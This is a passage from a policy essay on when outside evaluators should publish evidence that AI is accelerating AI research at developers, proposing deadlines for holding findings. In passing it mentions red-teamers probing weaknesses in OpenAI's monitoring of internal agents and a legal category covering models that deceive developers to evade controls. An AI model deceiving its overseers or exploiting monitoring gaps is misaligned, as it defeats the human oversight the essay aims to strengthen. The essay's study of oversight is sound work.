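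METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". It also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Seeing that evidence therefore might not settle the question.

Six weeks before the assessment, Cotra (2026) had made the general case, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that outside investigators should publish as much of their underlying evidence as they can. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. The paper gives three reasons. First, companies learn about one another's safety methods mainly from public documents, since sharing details privately with competitors is legally and socially difficult. Second, scientists outside the companies can't help set standards without the facts, and they gain less than employees do from faster development.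 Third, if an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether the evaluator was careful or just friendly to the company.

Cotra's first reason depends on rivals reading these documents and copying what works, which is also what worries Anthropic. Copying is welcome when it spreads a monitoring method, but evidence of acceleration is more awkward because it describes the research that rivals want to speed up. This problem doesn't affect the third reason. METR could be a careful evaluator and still be wrong about the 80%, and outsiders have no way to check.

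Cotra accepts that some redaction is necessary. When METR investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, it published its methods but not its prompts or code. Mowshowitz accepted Anthropic's redactions as a condition of getting any report, but suggested that Congress obtain the full version, by subpoena if necessary. That would give the information to people who can act on it and keep it from Anthropic's rivals, but outside scientists still couldn't check it.

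Better access may lead to more redaction. For the October review, Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part, but it removed nothing. The reviewers had seen only a written report. In November, METR controlled its own conclusions but had seen raw internal data, and Anthropic removed most of the best evidence. The number of redactions alone is a poor measure of a developer's openness, because a developer can keep it low by showing the monitor very little.

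### What a different release would have changed

The next table compares publication on 5 November with four alternatives. The last column assumes, as in the earlier illustration, that the response window has a 4% risk of closing each week.

| Alternative | Date | Difference | Chance that the window closes between the two dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic publishes its private wording | 14 August | 83 days earlier | 38% |
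| METR publishes a provisional headline halfway through | 20 September | 46 days earlier | 24% |
| METR holds until the day after Anthropic's stock-market debut | 20 November | 15 days later | 8% |
| METR saves the findings for a year-end report | 31 December | 56 days later | 28% |

Publishing the private wording would have gained the most time and required no outside check. The public only needed to read that the central estimate was just below 2 and that a higher figure was plausible. It's hard to see how that sentence would have helped a rival in August if the headline could come out in November. Some readers would have distrusted a company's estimate of its own speed, but they were already reading a less informative version of that estimate.

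A provisional headline from METR is harder to judge. It would have come eight days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, when an outside estimate would have been especially useful. METR's range was still 1.3 to 3 in November, so a wide range alone was no reason to stay silent in September. But the team might not yet have had the newer scores that made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump, and a government might respond differently to the two. METR also still depended on Anthropic to answer its requests, and could have lost access to the rest of the evidence if it had published a surprise headline in September.

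If the report had been held until after the share sale, investors would have bought shares without seeing it. Even a 15-day delay would have been hard to defend, since METR had finished its work. A year-end report would have let METR combine the assessment with its later tests of public models, but the two didn't need to be published together.

Risk reports already release evidence in batches. Anthropic published them in February and August, and METR's reviews followed about two to three months after each. Evidence that arose just after the February report could be about nine months old by the time the public saw an outside review of it.

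The evidence reached the public gradually, although nobody seems to have planned it that way. The figure for code came in June and the "not yet" in August. In September, International Business Times' *Claude Is Helping Build Its Own Successor* (2026) reported that AI led 26% of Anthropic's research and development. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Later that month, by Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. The estimate in the documentation for a Haiku model was about 1.7 times, which rose to about 1.9 with METR's additional scores from internal models.

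These steps moved in the same direction but were hard to combine. Lines of code, the share of work that AI leads, and the growth of benchmark scores are different quantities, so 26% of one can't be converted into a multiple of another. Readers also had no schedule for the next estimate. A planned gradual release would have reported the same measure, with its range, each time.

### Who changed their minds

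Cotra called the assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Häggström (2026) concluded in *Crunch time is now more than ever* that AI able to build its own successors was much closer than people had believed. The *AI 2027* forecasters shortened their timelines. METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration.

Mowshowitz updated only slightly and argued that others should have changed their minds months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their internal pace. The averaging rule supports part of his argument, since anyone who expected METR's report to raise their estimate should have raised it in advance.

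But there were good reasons to discount what the companies said. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the company's October prospectus as saying that "closing the loop", or having AI improve itself, was its core business plan, and that Anthropic expected to lose to rivals without it. A company with this plan benefits if investors believe the loop is already closing. Two months before the prospectus, Anthropic had told the public that the speed-up was not yet a factor of 2. The statements don't contradict each other, since one describes a plan and the other a measurement. Even so, a careful reader could reasonably wait for evidence from someone with less at stake.

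Earlier estimates also varied widely. The AI Futures Project reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate of the coding speed-up was 2x, with a lower bound of about 1.04x, while an April survey of Anthropic staff averaged 4x. The 12x figure that staff gave by October came from informal polls conducted with emoji reactions, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

Most of the people who announced new views were forecasters and commentators, who can't restrict research themselves. Anthropic could act, and its position also changed. When it filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), three days before METR published, the company was telling investors that it might soon meet the threshold. By 10 November it said it had met the threshold, basing this on the progress it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

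Anthropic can't have learned much about its own data from METR's assessment. The assessment may have made the weaker wording harder to defend, or the company may have been about to change it anyway, and the dates alone aren't enough to tell which.

Anthropic and Cotra still disagree about whether observed progress was enough to meet the threshold. One possible reason is that the threshold uses the fastest sustained earlier pace as its baseline, while METR used an average that may have been slow. If the fastest earlier pace was 20% above METR's baseline, a speed-up of 1.9 times against METR's baseline would be about 1.6 times against the threshold's.

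### What OpenAI and Google disclosed

Anthropic's September figures were part of a wider pattern. *AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026) reported two disclosures that week from leading labs about AI's role in building the next generation of models. But no other developer's evidence of acceleration went through an outside check like METR's.

METR did work with OpenAI on other questions. It evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before release in June. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, also spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in how OpenAI monitors its internal agents, and reported in October that they had found several new ones. Their work helps show whether OpenAI would notice an agent misbehaving, but not whether OpenAI's research has sped up. Mowshowitz considers OpenAI's statements consistent with METR's findings at Anthropic, but that is not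 independent confirmation.

Google gave a yes-or-no answer on whether its AI had reached critical levels for machine-learning research. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, the documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists two such levels, one for automation and one for acceleration, and marks both as "not reached". FutureSearch estimated about a 31% chance that Google would report reaching one by the end of 2027. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has also said that AI generates half of Google's new code. Neither statement shows how far Google is from the critical levels, and Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" has the same problem.

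Anthropic's figure can't be applied to other developers, because the benchmark estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, making their scores a poorer guide to capability.

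Tests of public models can cover more companies. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's evidence from these tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that the capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Such tests show what AI can do but not how much of a company's research it is doing, so they can't fill the gap left by internal records.

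Anthropic has the best-documented acceleration partly because it gave METR access. A minister who ranked companies by the published evidence would put Anthropic first and might regulate it hardest, even if OpenAI or Google was moving faster. Other developers would then have a good reason to refuse monitors access.

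## Setting a maximum delay and writing the release rule

A developer that fears punishment for its openness will keep finding reasons to postpone release, and a monitor that needs its cooperation will be tempted to accept them. Other fields set a maximum delay before anyone knows what the evidence will be. The table lists five such legal or professional limits, along with the times in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models.

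| Rule | What starts the clock | Limit | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Market Abuse Regulation, Article 17 | A company has information that would move its share price | As soon as possible, but the company may delay while three conditions hold | The public |
| International Health Regulations, Article 6 | A government has assessed a possible health emergency | 24 hours | World Health Organization (WHO) |
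| Google's Project Zero (security researchers) | A software maker receives a report of a flaw | 90 days, or 7 if attackers already use the flaw | The public |
| California's SB 53 | An AI developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Public authorities |
| New York's RAISE Act | A developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Public authorities |
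| EU code of practice | A developer learns of a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | EU AI Office |

### Share prices, outbreaks and software flaws

Of these rules, only the EU's market rule could require a company to publish evidence of acceleration. It covers any precise, non-public information about a company that would probably affect its share price significantly, whether or not the information is dangerous. A doubling of a developer's research pace could well qualify. But the rule applies only to companies that have sought or approved trading of their securities in the EU, so it doesn't cover a developer listed only in New York.

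ESMA's *MAR Guidelines on delay in the disclosure of inside information* (2026), a consultation paper from the EU's securities regulator, lists the current conditions for delay. A company may delay only if immediate disclosure is likely to harm its legitimate interests, the information does not conflict with its latest public statement on the same matter, and it can keep the information confidential. There is no maximum number of days, but the company must publish as soon as possible if it can no longer keep the information confidential, for instance because an accurate rumour is circulating.

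The ban on contradicting an earlier statement has applied since 5 June 2026, as the law firm Freshfields explains. Before that, a company could delay only if the delay was unlikely to mislead the public. The new test is narrower but easier to check. If a developer has told the public that AI has sped up its research by less than a factor of 2, and then measures 2.2, it can't hold back the new figure. A developer that had never mentioned the subject might be able to, which gives companies a reason to say less.

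The same reform removed the duty to disclose the intermediate steps of a "protracted process". A company negotiating a merger now has to announce the final outcome but not each stage of the talks. This works when a process has a clear end, but acceleration may not have one, so a monitor that copied the exemption might never have to publish.

The health rule has a much shorter limit, 24 hours, but its clock starts too late. It covers 196 countries, and its latest amendments took effect in September 2025, according to WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025). In the text published by the Council of the European Union, the 24 hours run from a government's assessment of the information, so a slow assessment postpones the deadline. The regulations partly address this by expecting countries to assess urgent reports within 48 hours. Neither limit helps if nobody recognises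 the outbreak. The West African Ebola epidemic probably began in December 2013, but Guinea did not notify the WHO until March 2014. A monitor's clock should therefore start when its data first cross a preset boundary, not when it finishes interpreting them.

Software researchers have a better reason to wait than most monitors do. Publishing a flaw tells attackers how to use it, while a private report lets the software maker fix it before anyone else learns of it. Once attackers are using the flaw, secrecy protects much less, and Project Zero cuts its limit from 90 days to 7. From September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to send authorities an early warning of any flaw under attack within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72.

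A monitor that delays a report can't count on the developer to correct the acceleration in the meantime, and the delay protects little once rivals know the research method in the report.

### What the AI laws leave out

The deadlines in the AI laws apply to incidents. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve actual harm, such as injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four. A developer that doubles its pace of research without any such incident has nothing to report under these clauses.

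Both laws also give developers a slower way to report evidence of acceleration. Large developers have to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. A developer in California can choose a different reasonable schedule, while in New York the state office has to agree to it. A developer that thinks automated research could lead to a loss of control might include that risk in the summary, but neither law requires anyone to measure the pace of research.

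These summaries are confidential. New York's office may share them with other government bodies. California's law explicitly lets officials share incident reports and whistleblowers' reports, but doesn't mention sharing the summaries. The public will get anonymised annual figures about incidents, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

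A developer's own safety framework may matter more. Both states require large developers to publish a framework with thresholds for dangerous capabilities, to follow it, and to avoid materially misleading statements about their compliance. If a company includes an acceleration threshold in its framework, as Anthropic has in its safety policy, these duties could give the threshold some legal force. A company without such a threshold doesn't have to add one.

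The laws could also miss an accelerating developer altogether. They apply to developers that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less computing power, so a newcomer whose AI was improving its algorithms quickly might stay below that threshold.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the code of practice sets deadlines of 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The code comes closer than the American laws to covering acceleration, because it lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities developers should consider when assessing risks. But developers send those assessments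 to the AI Office mainly when they release a model, so evidence from a model in internal use could go unreported for months.

### How well the limits work

Britain kept the older version of the EU's market rule, which sets no fixed maximum delay. *Primary Market Bulletin 59* (2025), from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British markets, reviewed 835 notices of delay from April 2022 to March 2024. The average delay was 35.2 days, about a week longer than in the FCA's previous review. For unscheduled financial news, the average fell from around 21 days to 15. A delay of 35 days would use up half of a 10-week slack.

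The FCA usually learns that a company delayed publication only after the delay has ended, and 43 companies notified it at least a week late. Others may not have notified it at all. The FCA's earlier review found only 49 notices of delay for 3,132 trading statements, which could mean either that most companies published very promptly or that many delayed without telling the FCA.

A follow-up in the FCA's *Primary Market Bulletin 65* (2026) found no widespread failures. The unusually long delays came mainly from companies that had misclassified information, or that had trouble reassessing whether they still had grounds to wait and sometimes hadn't reassessed at all.

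Fixed limits seem to do better. In 2021, software makers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws Project Zero reported, down from about 80 three years earlier, according to the project's own figures, which Google's Ryan Schoen published in 2022. Only one flaw passed its deadline and grace period in 2021. Other improvements in the industry may explain part of the change, and software makers may take more care with reports from a famous team at Google. No comparable public record exists yet for the AI laws.

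### How much of the slack a hold may use

A monitor can limit a hold to a share of the warning's slack rather than a fixed number of days, because no single number suits every warning. A 90-day hold may be reasonable for a software flaw, but it would make a warning with four weeks of slack useless.

Suppose, as before, that the response window is equally likely to close at any time up to some final date. A hold that uses up a fifth of the slack then cuts the chance of a timely response by a fifth. For the hold to be worthwhile, extra checking has to make receivers more than 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as likely to draw the right conclusion. For a hold that uses a share f of the slack, the required factor is

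1 ÷ (1 − f)

| Share of slack used | Required rise in the chance of a correct reading | The hold can't pay if that chance is already at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 90% |
| 20% | 25% | 80% |
| 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% |

The last column follows because no chance can exceed 100%. If officials would already read a report correctly 80% of the time, no amount of checking can justify a delay that uses up 20% of the slack.

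One-fifth of the slack is a reasonable starting maximum, since the best hold under the made-up curve from earlier never uses more than about 19% of it. Most holds should be shorter.

### The rule

A monitor could adopt the following rule before it receives any data.

1. Publish every finding within seven days of the data crossing the preset boundary, whether the finding is alarming or reassuring.
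2. To hold a finding for longer, write down the harm that publication would cause and what will have changed by the end of the hold.
3. Estimate the slack for each response that the finding could inform, and use the shortest one that is still above zero.
4. Set a date for the hold to expire, no more than a fifth of that slack after the data crossed the boundary. If this comes before the seven days are up, it replaces them. The finding comes out on that date unless the monitor has already published it.
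5. End the hold early if the reason for it disappears, an accurate rumour starts to circulate, the developer publicly contradicts the finding, or a government is about to make a decision that depends on it.
6. If only the details are sensitive, publish the headline and its range now, and set a separate expiry date for the details.
7. List what is missing from the publication, who wanted it left out and why.
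8. Within three months, compare the reasons for the hold with what actually happened, and publish the comparison.

If no response has any slack left, the monitor should publish immediately. It gains nothing by waiting, and someone else may know of a faster response.

The first step covers reassuring findings because reporting good and bad news at different rates can mislead people even if every report is true. *Strategic Persuasion Through Information Timeliness* (Gundogan and Bastopcu, 2026) models a sender who can't lie but chooses how often to send updates when the news is good and when it is bad. The receiver believes the latest update until the next one arrives. Suppose acceleration at a developer comes and goes in spells of 10 months on average. Without reports, regulators would assume it was happening, because they value recognising it 1.5 times as much as recognising its absence.

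If the developer's two reporting rates can add up to one report a month, the paper's formulas imply that the developer should report almost monthly when there is no acceleration, but only once every 20 months when there is. Regulators then believe there is no acceleration 81% of the time, although this is true only half the time. On average, they do no better than if they ignored the reports. More careful regulators would grow suspicious during a long silence, which would weaken the effect.

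A monitor can borrow the standard for its written reason from ESMA's proposals. ESMA would let a company wait while it gathers facts about an exceptional event such as a cyberattack, but only on objective and verifiable grounds and without undue delay. The company would have to publish as soon as investors could properly assess the event, even if more details were still to come. A monitor could meet that standard by writing that it is rerunning three tests and will have the results on 16 March, but not by writing only that it needs more time.

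Lists of acceptable reasons for delay tend to grow. In advice published by ESMA (2026), an advisory group asked for several more, including internal investigations, regulatory inquiries and litigation. A monitor should keep its own list short. The list should include an error that could trigger an irreversible response and details that would help rivals, but not a developer's product launch or share sale.

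A monitor may sometimes hold a report in the public interest, for example because it fears the report would start a race. For these holds, the EU's rule for banks is a better model than its rule for ordinary companies. A bank that wants to delay bad news to protect the financial system needs its regulator's consent, and the regulator has to check at least weekly that the grounds still exist. A monitor could let an outside panel decide whether to hold the report, with members who have no stake in the monitor's relationship with the developer.

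The monitor should file its reason for the hold and the expiry date with an outside body on the day the hold begins. Under the EU's market rule, a company normally explains a delay to its regulator only after disclosing the information, when it can fit the explanation to the outcome. A public notice would be an even stronger safeguard. In 2025, Project Zero began a trial in which, within a week of reporting a flaw, it publicly names the software and the deadline but gives no technical details. A monitor could do the same only if it announced every inquiry, because announcing only the alarming ones would reveal the finding.

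For missing material, the monitor can follow the California and New York laws. Under these laws, a developer that redacts a required document must describe and justify the redaction as far as secrecy allows. It must also keep the full version for five years, which makes a later review possible.

### One finding under two deadlines

Imagine a monitor that receives weekly scores for the unreleased models of a developer called Corvane. On Monday 1 March, the scores cross the monitor's boundary. From these scores, the monitor estimates that Corvane's models are improving 1.8 times as fast as they were a year ago, with a range of 1.2 to 2.6.

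On 2 March, Corvane warns that the questions from three of the twelve tests may have leaked into its training data, which would inflate the scores. Rerunning the tests with new questions will take two weeks. Corvane also asks the monitor to leave out computing records that show which research tasks its AI agents perform.

The monitor thinks officials have a 50% chance of reading the current evidence correctly, and an 80% chance after the rerun. Publishing now and revising later has a downside, because officials ignored two of the monitor's reports after its last public correction. The monitor puts this downside at a tenth of the value of an immediate report that officials were certain to read correctly. It hopes to inform a government order requiring human approval for large training runs. The government already has the power to issue the order but needs 10 weeks to bring it into force.

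The monitor has three choices. On the scale below, 1 is the value of that perfect immediate report.

| Choice | With 26 weeks of slack | With 4 weeks of slack |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now and never revise | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Publish now and revise after two weeks | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Hold for two weeks | 0.74 | 0.40 |

#### With 26 weeks of slack

If the window will close within 36 weeks, there are up to 26 weeks of slack, and the longest permitted hold is 36 days. The monitor needs only 15 days, so it sets the hold to expire on 16 March. On 3 March it files the expiry date and the reason for the hold with an outside auditor. It also writes a short version of the report that it can publish within hours if the news leaks.

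The rerun shows that two of the three tests had leaked. Without the inflated scores, the estimate falls to 1.6, with a range of 1.2 to 2.1. The monitor publishes this on 16 March and explains the delay. It agrees to withhold the computing records for three months because rivals could use them to learn which tasks to automate. In the report, the monitor states that these records exist, that Corvane asked for them to be left out, and that the headline estimate doesn't depend on them.

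In June the monitor reviews the hold. Nothing leaked, and the monitor kept to its date. But officials say they would have issued the same order at 1.8 as at 1.6, and that a clearly labelled provisional figure would not have reduced their trust in the monitor. If the loss from a revision is less than about 4% on the scale above, publishing first is better even with 26 weeks of slack. The monitor therefore lowers its estimate of that loss and plans to publish provisional figures in similar cases.

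#### With 4 weeks of slack

Now suppose the window will close within 14 weeks. The order still takes 10 weeks, which leaves at most 4 weeks of slack, and the longest permitted hold is 5.6 days. The rerun would use about half the slack, so it would be justified only if it doubled the chance of a correct reading. The monitor expects it to raise that chance only from 50% to 80%.

The monitor publishes on 3 March, under the headline that Corvane's progress has probably sped up, by a factor of between 1.2 and 2.6. In the next sentence, the monitor warns that three of the twelve tests may be unreliable and promises a revision by 16 March. It withholds the computing records on the same terms as before.

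Officials start drafting the order that day. When the revised estimate of 1.6 arrives, they adjust the order and continue. It comes into force on 12 May, while a hold until 16 March would have delayed it until 25 May. That 13-day delay would have cut the chance that the order is in time from 27% to 13%. With 26 weeks of slack, the same delay would cut it only from 71% to 66%.

The published range already included the revised estimate, and readers knew which tests were in doubt. Corvane may still object that the monitor published a figure it knew might be wrong. That objection would be stronger if the government's only possible response were irreversible, such as destroying a model. The monitor would then weigh an error much more heavily, and might spend all 5.6 days checking the three suspect tests before publishing.

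### Signs that a rule is failing

The easiest way to defeat the rule is to renew a hold whenever it expires. Each extension seems harmless because it is short, but the risk accumulates. If the window has a 4% risk of closing each week, one two-week extension lowers the chance of a timely response by 8%, and six in a row lower it by 39%. A renewal with the same written reason as last time is a warning sign. A monitor could allow one renewal, and require both a new fact and the approval of someone who didn't choose the original hold. The renewed hold should still end within a fifth of the slack.

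A monitor may also move its threshold after seeing a result. Suppose the threshold was 1.5 times the old pace, and the monitor measures 1.6 times, then decides that only a doubling matters. Outsiders can spot this by checking whether the threshold is newer than the data. The monitor should report the result under the old threshold and apply the new one only to later evidence.

Developers can do the same with their own frameworks. California and New York give them 30 days to publish and justify a material change, so a developer could raise an acceleration threshold just before crossing it and explain the change weeks later.

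Leaks become more likely the longer a hold lasts and the more people know about it. If 20 people know of a finding and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in any week, there is a 33% chance of a leak within two weeks and a 63% chance within five. Early signs of a leak include unusually specific questions from journalists and sudden moves in a developer's share price. A monitor should keep a list of everyone who knows, as companies must under the EU's market rule, and count how often someone else makes its findings public first. If that happens often, its holds are too long or too many people know about them.

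The opposite failure is an alarm that sounds so often that people stop responding. The minister in the earlier examples, who starts at 20% and acts above 30%, should tolerate many false alarms. If the alarm catches 90% of real cases, the minister should still act on it unless it also sounds in more than about 52% of cases with no acceleration.

People may lose patience much sooner. In a study of American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in places with more false alarms. A one-standard-deviation rise in the share of false alarms raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. The most natural explanation is that fewer people took shelter, though the study didn't observe individual decisions.

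A monitor that cares about its reputation can end up exaggerating or downplaying threats. *Warning Against Recurring Risks* (Alizamir, de Véricourt and Wang, 2020) models an agency, inspired by the WHO, that gets private early information about a series of threats. Its reputation is how accurate its audience believes that information to be. The agency wants its audience to respond properly to the current threat, but also to listen to its future warnings.

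An agency with a low reputation downplays threats, and does so more as its reputation improves. One with a high reputation sometimes exaggerates, and does so more as its reputation declines. Only an agency with a moderate reputation passes on exactly what it knows. Alizamir and colleagues suggest that this could explain some false alarms and missed warnings in practice. The model also implies that a respected monitor whose reputation has started to slip might be most tempted to overstate its next finding.

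This would be slow to show up in a monitor's track record. If a monitor gives ten warnings, each with a stated probability of 70%, and only five prove right, bad luck is a plausible explanation. Serious findings of acceleration may be too rare to provide even ten cases. Outsiders can check a single warning much sooner if the monitor publishes its boundary in advance and releases the data afterwards, because they can see whether the data crossed the boundary.
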